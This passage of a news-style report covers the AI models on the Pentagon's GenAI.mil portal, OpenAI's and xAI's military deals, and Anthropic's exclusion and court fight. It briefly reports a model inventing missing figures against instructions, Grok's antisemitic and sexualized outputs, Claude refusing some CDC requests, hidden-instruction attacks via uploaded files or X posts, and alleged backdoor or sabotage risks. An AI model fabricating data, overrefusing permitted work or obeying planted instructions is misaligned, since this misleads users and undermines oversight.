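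GPT-5.6 Terra was already available to government customers by then. Amazon Web Services (AWS) added Terra and Luna to its government cloud on August 24, according to its announcement, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). This does not show that ChatGPT Mil runs on Amazon's cloud.

Cost may be one reason to choose a middle model, though neither OpenAI nor the department has given it as a reason. Husain expected government users to want more tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and suppliers commonly charge for. He predicted that cost per completed task would become a larger concern as models grew more capable. With 3 million potential users, even a small difference in cost per task would add up.

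### Suggested uses, and one worked through

In February OpenAI suggested using ChatGPT Mil for summaries of policy documents, contracting materials, internal reports and compliance checklists. Before the launch, an OpenAI official told Tucker that Northern Command, which defends the US homeland, might use it to plan disaster response with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The official also suggested that logisticians could use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates or draft transportation requirements.

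Vincent's source also gave travel forms and "responding to contracting opportunities" as examples. The second is strange for military staff, who usually publish such opportunities for companies to answer. It may refer to contractors, who can also use the portal.

These ideas came from a supplier before the product was in wide use. A defense official told Tucker they personally preferred ChatGPT for "text-based work" and Gemini for searching, but gave no test results.

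Suppose a hurricane has cut off power along a coast, and FEMA has asked Northern Command for 12 generators. A logistics officer has to draft the transportation requirement, which states what must move, where and by when. The officer has three unclassified files: FEMA's request, a depot's equipment list and a requirement from last year's storm.

The officer creates a project, uploads the files and asks ChatGPT Mil to write a new requirement in last year's format. The officer also tells it to take equipment figures only from the depot's list, cite the row for each one, and write "missing" where a figure is missing from the list. Without that last instruction, a model may fill in a plausible number.

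The draft comes back in the right format, with a total weight of 48,000 pounds. The officer checks this against the list, which gives 4,000 pounds for each of the 12 generators, and the total is correct. But the list has no height for two of them, and the model has filled in the same height as for the other ten, despite the instruction. The officer phones the depot and learns that those two are mounted on trailers and are too tall for the planned trucks.

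The delivery date is also wrong because the model copied it from last year's document. The officer replaces it with the date in FEMA's request, orders different transport for the two tall generators, and sends the corrected requirement to the person who normally approves it.

ChatGPT Mil saved the officer some typing and formatting here, though the checking still takes time. The officer could save the prompt as a custom GPT for the next storm, but would still have to check the new figures.

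### Data terms and "all lawful uses"

In February, OpenAI promised to keep portal data in the government environment and not to train its public or commercial models on it. These promises presumably rest on contract clauses, which the department has not published.

The 2025 contracts do let the department share some information with suppliers. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Under the contracts, all four companies could receive test datasets based on the department's needs and briefings on its missions. The article does not link this sharing to what people type into the portal.

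OpenAI also promised safeguards "at the model and platform level". A company can train a model to decline certain requests, and separate software on the platform can scan requests and answers and block some of them. OpenAI did not list the safeguards for GenAI.mil, but said they would support "all lawful uses", the kind of term that Anthropic refused to accept without exceptions.

Such safeguards can still block unlawful requests. If an employee asks for a forged hotel receipt to attach to a travel claim, the model can decline without breaking OpenAI's promise. Safeguards can also protect against problems unrelated to the user's purpose, such as instructions an attacker has hidden in an uploaded document. OpenAI may have mainly meant this kind, since it said the safeguards would promote "robustness and reliability".

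Many requests are harder to judge because their legality depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, emails that trick people into revealing their passwords are usually used for crime, but a Navy security team might lawfully write one to test sailors. ChatGPT Mil would block that lawful use if it refused to write the email, but if it complied, it might help someone who has broken into an employee's account. "All lawful uses" therefore can't exactly describe the model's behavior. It makes more sense as a limit on what OpenAI's policies may forbid, though only the contract could confirm that.

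The department considered asking for fewer refusals. A contract document from around February 2026 describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI said that the document was a draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract did not contain it. A department spokesperson said that no active contract with OpenAI contained the phrase.

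A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and eventually said the document was not final. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI and the department may well be right, but neither gave The Intercept the signed text, which would settle the matter.

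Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". It could also mean that the department wanted fewer mistaken refusals, such as when an ammunition officer asks how to store explosives safely. The public ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. A military planner could have a lawful reason to ask for the same help, and OpenAI has not said how ChatGPT Mil would respond. The "Mission Models" may in any case have been meant for work outside the portal.

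### OpenAI's national security principles

OpenAI published a set of principles for government work on July 8, 2026. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies them to the company's existing work with the department, which presumably includes ChatGPT Mil.

In the principles, OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. High-stakes decisions include those about the use of force and those about a person's liberty, legal status or access to essential services. For example, a custom GPT could summarize a family's application for medical care for an official to read, but could not automatically reject it.

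OpenAI's principles do not categorically exclude offensive operations or help with choosing targets, though the company promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of the targeting process. People must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, such as the type of target, the area and the time limit, but they do not have to approve each action.

OpenAI's principles could still prohibit some lawful uses. For example, they would rule out inferring sensitive traits from Americans' data and using them to disadvantage people, even if the law allowed an agency to do so. The department could then cite "all lawful uses", and the outcome would depend on the contract. OpenAI can also revise the principles, which it expects to develop through individual cases, much as courts develop case law.

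Enforcement would also be difficult. OpenAI suggests audit logs and software that detects misuse, but accepts that it may have limited visibility in sensitive settings. It argues that public institutions should do the main oversight. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) describes a program it announced in August to help them. OpenAI also supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

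### Whether personnel may use it in combat

OpenAI and department officials told Tucker in background talks that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT is poorly suited to combat because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power. The department is testing other tools for combat.

No published rule for the portal makes that wish a ban. The launch release describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work" but does not forbid other uses. Combat can be lawful, so the promise to support "all lawful uses" seems to include it, and OpenAI's principles do not rule it out.

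The ban on classified data is binding and keeps most war plans off the portal, but it does not limit what unclassified data can be used for. A logistician could use ChatGPT Mil to schedule fuel deliveries to an air base during a bombing campaign if the schedule was unclassified. The officials did not say whether they would count that as combat.

### The separate agreement for classified networks

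On February 27, 2026, less than three weeks after announcing the portal deal, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. ChatGPT Mil is a separate deployment for unclassified work only, but the two have a common origin because the classified deal amended the 2025 pilot contract, according to documents The Intercept obtained.

OpenAI made the deal hours after the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees that afternoon that the government would let the company build its own "safety stack", or layers of protection around the model. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed".

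OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out using the company's models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. To enforce these limits, OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, control the safety software itself and involve its own staff with security clearances. It could also end the contract if the government broke the terms.

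The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than the three limits. It allows use for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this most clearly on weapons, where it cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by its January 2023 date. The text on surveillance is less clear because it names several laws without specifying their versions and adds "applicable" department directives.

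Surveillance drew the most criticism. The first version banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and TechRadar said this wording left room for mass domestic surveillance. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this in an article that techyes reposted, saying the system could not be used to analyze Americans' data in bulk.

OpenAI and the department tightened the language on March 2. The new text bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies, such as phone location history. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The revision closes the most obvious gap, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still exempt information about Americans that analysts collect while investigating foreigners.

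OpenAI argued that the cloud-only rule keeps its models from powering fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model running on the weapon itself. This argument is convincing for a drone that has lost its connection, but less so for a connected weapon that receives targets from a model in a data center. The contract and OpenAI's monitoring would matter more for connected weapons.

Outsiders can't check most of this. In March The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only "snippets" of the deal. Documents it obtained later show that OpenAI engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The government blacked out the documents' entire section on "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the documents it had received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may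 include one.

OpenAI told The Intercept in September that its three limits were in the signed agreement. The company describes them as limits on "OpenAI technology", so as company policy they should also cover ChatGPT Mil. The published contract clauses apply to "the AI System" in the classified deal, and OpenAI has not said whether that term includes ChatGPT Mil.

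## Grok for Government, Starshield AI's version

The department named the supplier as xAI when it agreed in December 2025 to add Grok to GenAI.mil, but was calling the company Starshield AI by the time Grok went live in August 2026. Elon Musk controls the business under both names. Most objections to Grok on the portal concern the chatbot's past behavior or Musk's other dealings with the government.

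### Who the supplier is

xAI began as Musk's AI startup and launched Grok at the end of 2023. On February 2, 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, had acquired xAI, as Berg reported in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (2026). The deal also brought in X. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, but Musk kept control. The company's filing for the sale put his share of the voting power at 85.1%, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

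xAI became SpaceXAI on July 6, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Musk had said in May that it would stop being a separate company under SpaceX. In October he announced another name, SpaceXSI, after Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence", as Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026).

Starshield is SpaceX's name for the satellite services it sells to governments, which include secure communications and Earth observation, according to SpaceX's *Starshield* page. SpaceX sees these services as a way to win more federal business, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). "Starshield AI" is therefore probably a brand that groups Grok with these services, though it could also be a separate legal entity. Vincent described the product only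 as an xAI Grok model tailored for federal use.

The supplier's name changed between December 22, 2025 and August 31, 2026, the dates of the department's two releases on Grok. Other documents don't narrow that period much. The department named SpaceX as its partner in a separate agreement on May 1, and its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, still wrote "xAI" in a court statement filed on June 15. In the August release, officials did not explain whether they had amended the December agreement, signed a new one or only adopted a new brand. The new name has caused some confusion. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use* (2026) names Starshield AI as the company that signed the 2025 contract, but it was xAI.

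### From the 2025 contract to the launch

On July 14, 2025, the day the CDAO announced the contract, xAI launched Grok for Government, a set of products for federal agencies, local governments and national security users. The company offered its latest model, Grok 4, through the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, according to CBS News' *Pentagon to start using Grok as part of a $200 million contract*.

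In September, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could buy Grok for 42 cents. The deal covered Grok 4 and a cheaper version, Grok 4 Fast, until March 2027. FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, reported that it followed delays caused by controversies at xAI. That price can't cover the cost of running a model for a large agency, so xAI was presumably taking a loss to enter the federal market. The offer predates GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon has not said whether it affects the price of the portal's version.

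xAI's December announcement covered both the portal and a long-term partnership to supply "government-optimized" models for classified operations. The department aimed to have Grok on the portal in early 2026. In January, Hegseth said at SpaceX's Starbase site in Texas that Grok would go live "later this month", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. It arrived seven months later. In the launch release, officials gave no reason for the delay.

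The classified work moved faster, and by February 23 xAI had signed an agreement to let the military use Grok in classified systems, where Claude had been the only model, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI reportedly accepted the department's terms without reservation (Abdullahi, *Elon Musk's xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems*, 2026). On May 1 the department announced a further round of classified-network deals with SpaceX, Google, Nvidia and others (Setty, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*, 2026). SpaceX's deal allows "lawful operational use", according to Gizmodo's *US Military Rolls Out Custom Versions of ChatGPT and Grok for 'Warfighters'*. The department has probably asked for similar terms on the portal.

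In his June court statement, Stanley disclosed that a "Grok Gov Model" was already running in the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment. He wrote that Maven had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, and he credited the Grok model with making the operation more efficient. Air Force Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) describes this as Grok helping to deploy the munitions, but the statement is vague about Grok's part. According to TerraDaily's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Claude originally powered the targeting program, and the government acknowledged in March that the military was still using Claude in the war. Stanley also had a reason to stress the military's need for Grok, since he was supporting a motion that would protect xAI's power supply.

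The military had a version of Grok in Maven, a targeting system, at least two months before office workers could use one on GenAI.mil. Maven and GenAI.mil run on different networks and need different approvals. Maven's users are specialists, whereas the portal has to be ready for anyone in a workforce of 3 million.

### The features and the two suggested uses

According to the Department of War, portal users get "deep-thinking inference", three reasoning modes, customizable workspaces, persistent projects and reusable playbooks. "Inference" means running a trained model to produce an answer. In deep thinking, the model writes out intermediate steps first, which takes more time and computing power but often helps with problems with several parts.

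The three modes let users decide how much of this work the model does. Officials did not define them, but the names suggest that Fast gives quick answers, Expert spends longer on a problem, and Auto lets the software choose. Users would have little reason to wait for Expert on a simple task such as shortening a paragraph.

Projects presumably keep files and conversations together, as they do in ChatGPT Mil. A customizable workspace would let an office arrange its tools and material to suit its work. The department describes playbooks as a way to "capture and scale institutional knowledge". They appear to be saved procedures, like custom GPTs or the instructions in a Gemini agent.

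One of the two uses in the release is market research for purchasing staff. Before the government buys something, its buyers usually find out which companies could supply it, on what terms, and whether small businesses could compete. Suppose a contracting officer at an air base needs a company to maintain 300 air conditioners, and nine companies have answered a request for information. The officer uploads the replies and runs a playbook that a colleague wrote to have Grok list each company's size, experience and price.

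One company quotes $240 per unit per year. Another quotes $70 per unit per visit and recommends four visits a year, or $280 per unit. In a hasty answer, the second company could appear cheaper because 70 is less than 240. Expert mode should be more likely to convert both quotes to a yearly total for all 300 units, $72,000 against $84,000, but the officer still needs to check the arithmetic and the number of visits. The playbook also needs checking, because if the colleague included an outdated definition of a small business, everyone who reuses the playbook will repeat the mistake.

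The officer in this example supplied all the information. The release does not mention web search, and without it Grok could miss companies that entered the market after its training ended.

The other suggested use is supply-chain management for logisticians. A logistician could upload a list of truck parts and their suppliers and ask which parts come from only one company. Grok could answer that from the list alone, but it would be harder to discover that two apparently independent suppliers buy the same metal casting from one foundry, because that may not be in any of the logistician's files.

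### The undisclosed model

The department has not named the version of Grok on the portal. Vincent's report on the launch gives a version for ChatGPT but none for Grok, and neither xAI nor SpaceX responded to her request for comment.

Grok for Government could run on any of several models. The 2025 offers to federal agencies were for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 to the public in July 2026 for coding, agentic tasks and "knowledge work", and Musk called it roughly comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.7 but much faster, as Peers reported in The Information. Nothing links Grok 4.5 to GenAI.mil, and a product that went through months of security review may well run on an older model.

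Stanley's "Grok Gov Model" may be related to the portal's version. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that he told the court the military relies on "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products. But he was writing about Maven, and the portal could have a different derivative.

Without a version number, users can't look up published test results for the model they are using. If an answer changes between September and November, they also can't tell whether the cause was their wording or the supplier replacing the model.

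### What happened to the data from X

The Department of War's two releases on Grok describe rather different products. In December, the department promised "real-time global insights from the X platform" that would give personnel a "decisive information advantage". xAI called this access "unique" and also listed agentic tools, a research platform and an application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. The August release mentions none of these features.

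It is unclear whether portal users have the X feature. Lopez did not mention it in his article on the launch. Officials would have had good reason to advertise something neither Google nor OpenAI could match, so it was probably not ready on August 31. The department promised Google Search with Gemini from the start, so live information is possible at this security level. But ChatGPT Mil reportedly came with an "Offline Search" feature, and the department may prefer that approach for newer products.

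The promise was vague even in December. *Elon Musk's xAI inks new deal with War Department* (2026), from The Blaze, a conservative outlet friendly to the deal, noted that there was no indication of what the insights would include. They could have been anything from a search box for public posts to a regular summary of trends.

A search of live posts would help most when official reports lag behind events. After an earthquake near a port, for example, people might post photos of a cracked pier hours before the port authority publishes an assessment. A transport planner could ask Grok for these posts, sort them by time and place, and phone the port about the most worrying ones.

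The same planner could easily be misled. Someone might repost a photo from an earlier earthquake, or a hostile government might run a hundred accounts reporting the same false road closure. A summary can make this worse by turning a hundred copies of one lie into "many users report". Attackers could also hide instructions in a post, hoping Grok will follow them. Links to the original posts would help with old photos and fake accounts, but hidden instructions require safeguards in the software.

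Searches can also give information away. If Grok sent a planner's question to X's ordinary servers, the wording could show which port the military was interested in. The department could avoid this by copying public posts into the government environment and searching them there. That copy would contain many posts by Americans, so the department would need rules on who could search them and for what purpose.

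### Grok's record of harmful output

Grok's best-known failure came a week before xAI's contract. After an update on July 7, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in some responses, according to AFP's *Elon Musk's xAI inks Pentagon deal for contentious Grok chatbot* (2025). xAI formally apologized for the antisemitic output, and the contract announcement followed within days, FedScoop reported.

In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised concerns about the contract, citing the antisemitic output and questioning xAI's access to sensitive government data, according to SecureWorld (2026). Her question about data access remains partly open because the department has not announced a promise about training for Grok like the ones Google and OpenAI made for their products.

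Early in 2026 the complaints shifted to images. Regulators were paying closer attention to xAI after Grok spread sexualized images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). In mid-2026 a Labour member of the British Parliament filed a High Court claim alleging that Grok had generated sexually explicit images of her without her consent. French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into whether the deepfake controversies had served to inflate xAI's value before a corporate transaction. SecureWorld describes both cases and mentions reports that people inside xAI were concerned about the model generating child sexual abuse material.

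In the filing for its share sale, SpaceX warned investors that it expected hundreds of millions of dollars in legal costs from lawsuits and investigations, including some over deepfakes, according to TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*. The total also covers copyright and privacy disputes, so it doesn't show the cost of the deepfake cases alone.

These episodes involved the public Grok. The department did not list image generation among the features of Grok for Government. If the portal's version can't make images, the deepfake cases are mostly evidence of how carefully the company tests its products. The Hitler episode is more relevant to the portal because it involved text, which is what users there will mainly ask for. A biased model could also do harm in less obvious ways. For example, a personnel officer who asked for summaries of 20 job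 applications might not notice that Grok's summaries described some groups of applicants less favorably than others.

Grok's antisemitic answers in July 2025 began after an update. A government version can behave well in testing and then change when the supplier alters the model or its standing instructions, and DISA's security review might not catch this. The department could test for such changes by putting a fixed set of questions to Grok after every update, including some that drew the antisemitic answers. It may already do this, but officials did not include any safety results in the August release.

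The department has mostly answered doubts about Grok by stressing its value. Stanley called it a "critical national security" tool, and in the launch release officials called it "top-tier" and welcomed it as another option for personnel. These statements don't address Warren's first concern, because a valuable tool can still produce bigoted text. xAI's apology did address it, but that apology was for one version of the public chatbot and is weak evidence about a government version released a year later.

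### Musk's other roles

The department depends on Musk for much more than a chatbot. Washington Technology reported that in 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the military's main program for launching national security satellites. Hegseth visited Starbase in January, days after SpaceX won a $739 million Space Force contract, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract*. A month later, SpaceX and xAI were competing in a secretive Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026).

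Musk had also worked for the government on an effort to cut federal contracts before xAI won one. Fortune (2025) pointed to that overlap and to his public quarrel with Trump in June 2025. Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk suggested he would decommission the Dragon capsule, NASA's main means of taking astronauts to and from the International Space Station.

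A similar quarrel would do little damage to GenAI.mil, because users could switch to Gemini or ChatGPT the same day. SpaceX's launches would be much harder to replace. The department says Grok helps to eliminate vendor lock, which is reasonable if the worry is dependence on Google for chatbots. But each new contract with SpaceX also gives Musk more influence over the department and the department more reason to avoid a dispute with him.

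The lawsuit in which Stanley testified is an example of this. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI over 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power the data centers behind Grok. The NAACP alleges that xAI installed them without the permits the Clean Air Act requires. xAI says the rules don't apply because the turbines are temporary and mobile. The Justice Department says Mississippi, which runs the permit program, decided no permit was necessary. It also asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that losing the turbines could impair military operations. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, one of the legal groups representing the NAACP, called the motion "a desperate attempt to protect wealthy corporations".

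## Claude, the model that was kept out

Anthropic's Claude had IL5 approval six months before GenAI.mil opened. Anthropic also won one of the CDAO's four contracts in July 2025, and the department had cleared the company for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two lawsuits over Claude's exclusion, recounted this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The contract was the obstacle, though the portal's version might still have needed its own tests.

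### Where the "any lawful use" term came from

The dispute began over GenAI.mil. In fall 2025 the department and Anthropic started discussing how to put Claude on the portal. The department told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". The clause would also have covered the department's contractors and subcontractors.

Anthropic's rules for the department were already looser than those for its commercial customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. In the talks, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without human involvement.

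Hegseth made the demand general policy in a January 9, 2026 memo on AI strategy, which ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. In the same part of the memo, he promised "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". Because the requirement applies to every supplier, it probably explains OpenAI's similar promise in February.

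### The deadline and the designation

Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and under secretary Emil Michael traded emails and draft contract language from early December. Amodei also made his case publicly in a long essay in January and an interview with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said, according to press reports, that the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

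Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Judge Lin, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

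Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

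Michael afterwards set out the reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2, Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. The department's chief information officer then ordered its organizations to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. Lin dates the order to March 5, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the appeals court's opinion, gives March 6.

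Michael and Amodei were still negotiating after the designation. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### Why the department rejects a supplier's limits

The department mainly argues that Congress and the courts set the legal limits on the military, and that the president and the secretary make decisions within them. It says that if a supplier adds its own limits, an unelected company can rule out an operation that the law allows. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over the military's operational decisions.

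Suppose a base uses an automated system to shoot down incoming aircraft, some of them with pilots, because an attack could come too fast for a person to approve each shot. Military lawyers consider the system lawful, but the supplier's lawyers might call it lethal autonomous warfare. If the commander has to settle that question with the supplier before an attack, people could die because of the delay. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed something similar at a meeting on December 4, 2025, where they said the department would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of the company's two limits.

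In his March memo, Michael also called Claude unreliable as a military tool. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable it or change its behavior during an operation, that new data from the company could degrade it, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He said the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those in the law, became "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. The last complaint was about a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor.

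Parts of the memo did not hold up well. The government later backed away from the claim about backdoors, and it did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company can't reach a model once the department has it. Lin found no evidence that the "approval role" Michael objected to went beyond the offer to grant exceptions. Amodei had also told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation in question.

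The concern about refusals is stronger, because a supplier can train a model to decline certain tasks before delivering it. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. But a planner who gets a refusal during an operation loses time even if the supplier meant no harm.

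Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, makes the department's case without accusing Anthropic of hostility. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to the "operational uncertainty" that follows when the supplier of an essential tool keeps control over lawful military uses of it.

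### Why Anthropic wanted two exceptions

In his February statement, Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He gave different reasons for the two limits.

The limit on autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given how grave a mistake could be. For example, a model that identified vehicles correctly 99% of the time would still misidentify 20 out of 2,000. A person checking each target might catch some of those errors, but a fully autonomous weapon would attack before anyone could check. Amodei referred to what "today's technology" could do, so this objection might weaken as models improve.

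He argued that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. Anthropic believed that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Suppose an agency lawfully buys phone location records for a whole city. A few analysts could follow only a few people, so most residents would have some privacy because tracking them was too much work. A model could go through all the records, match them with public posts and list everyone who had attended a protest. If each step is lawful, an "all lawful uses" clause permits the whole process. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

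Congress had not closed this gap in the law, and Anthropic did not want to supply the tool in the meantime. The department could reasonably answer that Congress should close such gaps. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. He also wrote that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and were not meant to second-guess the department's expertise.

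Anthropic would have had less power than the word "veto" suggests. The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic might never have found out. The limits would therefore have protected Americans less than their supporters may assume.

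### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth used two laws to exclude Anthropic. On March 9, 2026, Anthropic sued in the federal district court for Northern California over the designation under one law and asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the designation under the other. It could not combine the cases because only the D.C. Circuit can review exclusions made under the second law.

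| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 effort to protect the department's sensitive systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may use it | The defense secretary | The heads of federal agencies |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
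| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology products |
| Supplier's right to respond | No standard hearing beforehand; officials must notify Congress | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Set aside, August 27, 2026 | Upheld, September 25, 2026 |

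The 2018 law is broader in ways that helped the department. The older law concerns the actions of "an adversary", which is an odd description of an American company in a contract dispute, especially since the department's 2012 instructions on that law referred to foreign intelligence, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The 2018 law applies to "any person", which plainly includes such a company. It also uses "manipulate", which can cover more conduct than the older law's "subvert", a word that suggests an attempt to undermine something.

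### Judge Lin's rulings against the department

Lin blocked the government's actions in March with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She described the case as touching on "an important public debate" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Anthropic, *Brief of Petitioner*, 2026).

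On August 27 Lin issued her final decision. She ruled that the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's post on X were unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people or companies for protected speech. She relied heavily on the officials' words. Michael had cited Anthropic's behavior in the press as a reason for the designation, and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings people can't fully inspect. That left "trust" as the only concern specific to Anthropic, and Lin found this distrust rested mainly on the company's criticism of the administration.

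She also cited conduct that seemed inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before calling it a threat, and Michael had kept negotiating after the designation. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. The NSA, which is part of the department, had begun using the model, according to news reports.

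The threat to use the Defense Production Act is perhaps the weakest of these examples. If the department was really concerned about the restrictions, it could have addressed that by forcing Anthropic to supply Claude without them or by buying from someone else. The two threats are harder to reconcile with Michael's claim that Anthropic was a "hostile party" that might tamper with its own product.

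Lin also ruled against the department on the 2010 law. Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and the government admitted procedural errors. The law allows an exclusion only if "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available, but the department's records did not show which ones it had considered. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government penalized it, since nothing showed that the matter was too urgent to allow one.

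Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic went even further. If a company builds trucks for the Army and also sells delivery vans to shops, the 2010 law might let the department keep Claude out of a sensitive system that the company supplies. But Hegseth's post would have stopped the company from using Claude even to answer emails about the vans. Lin called this a "secondary boycott" and ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose it.

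Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its separation-of-powers claim and ruled for some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only temporary steps. She also wrote that the department was "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the department

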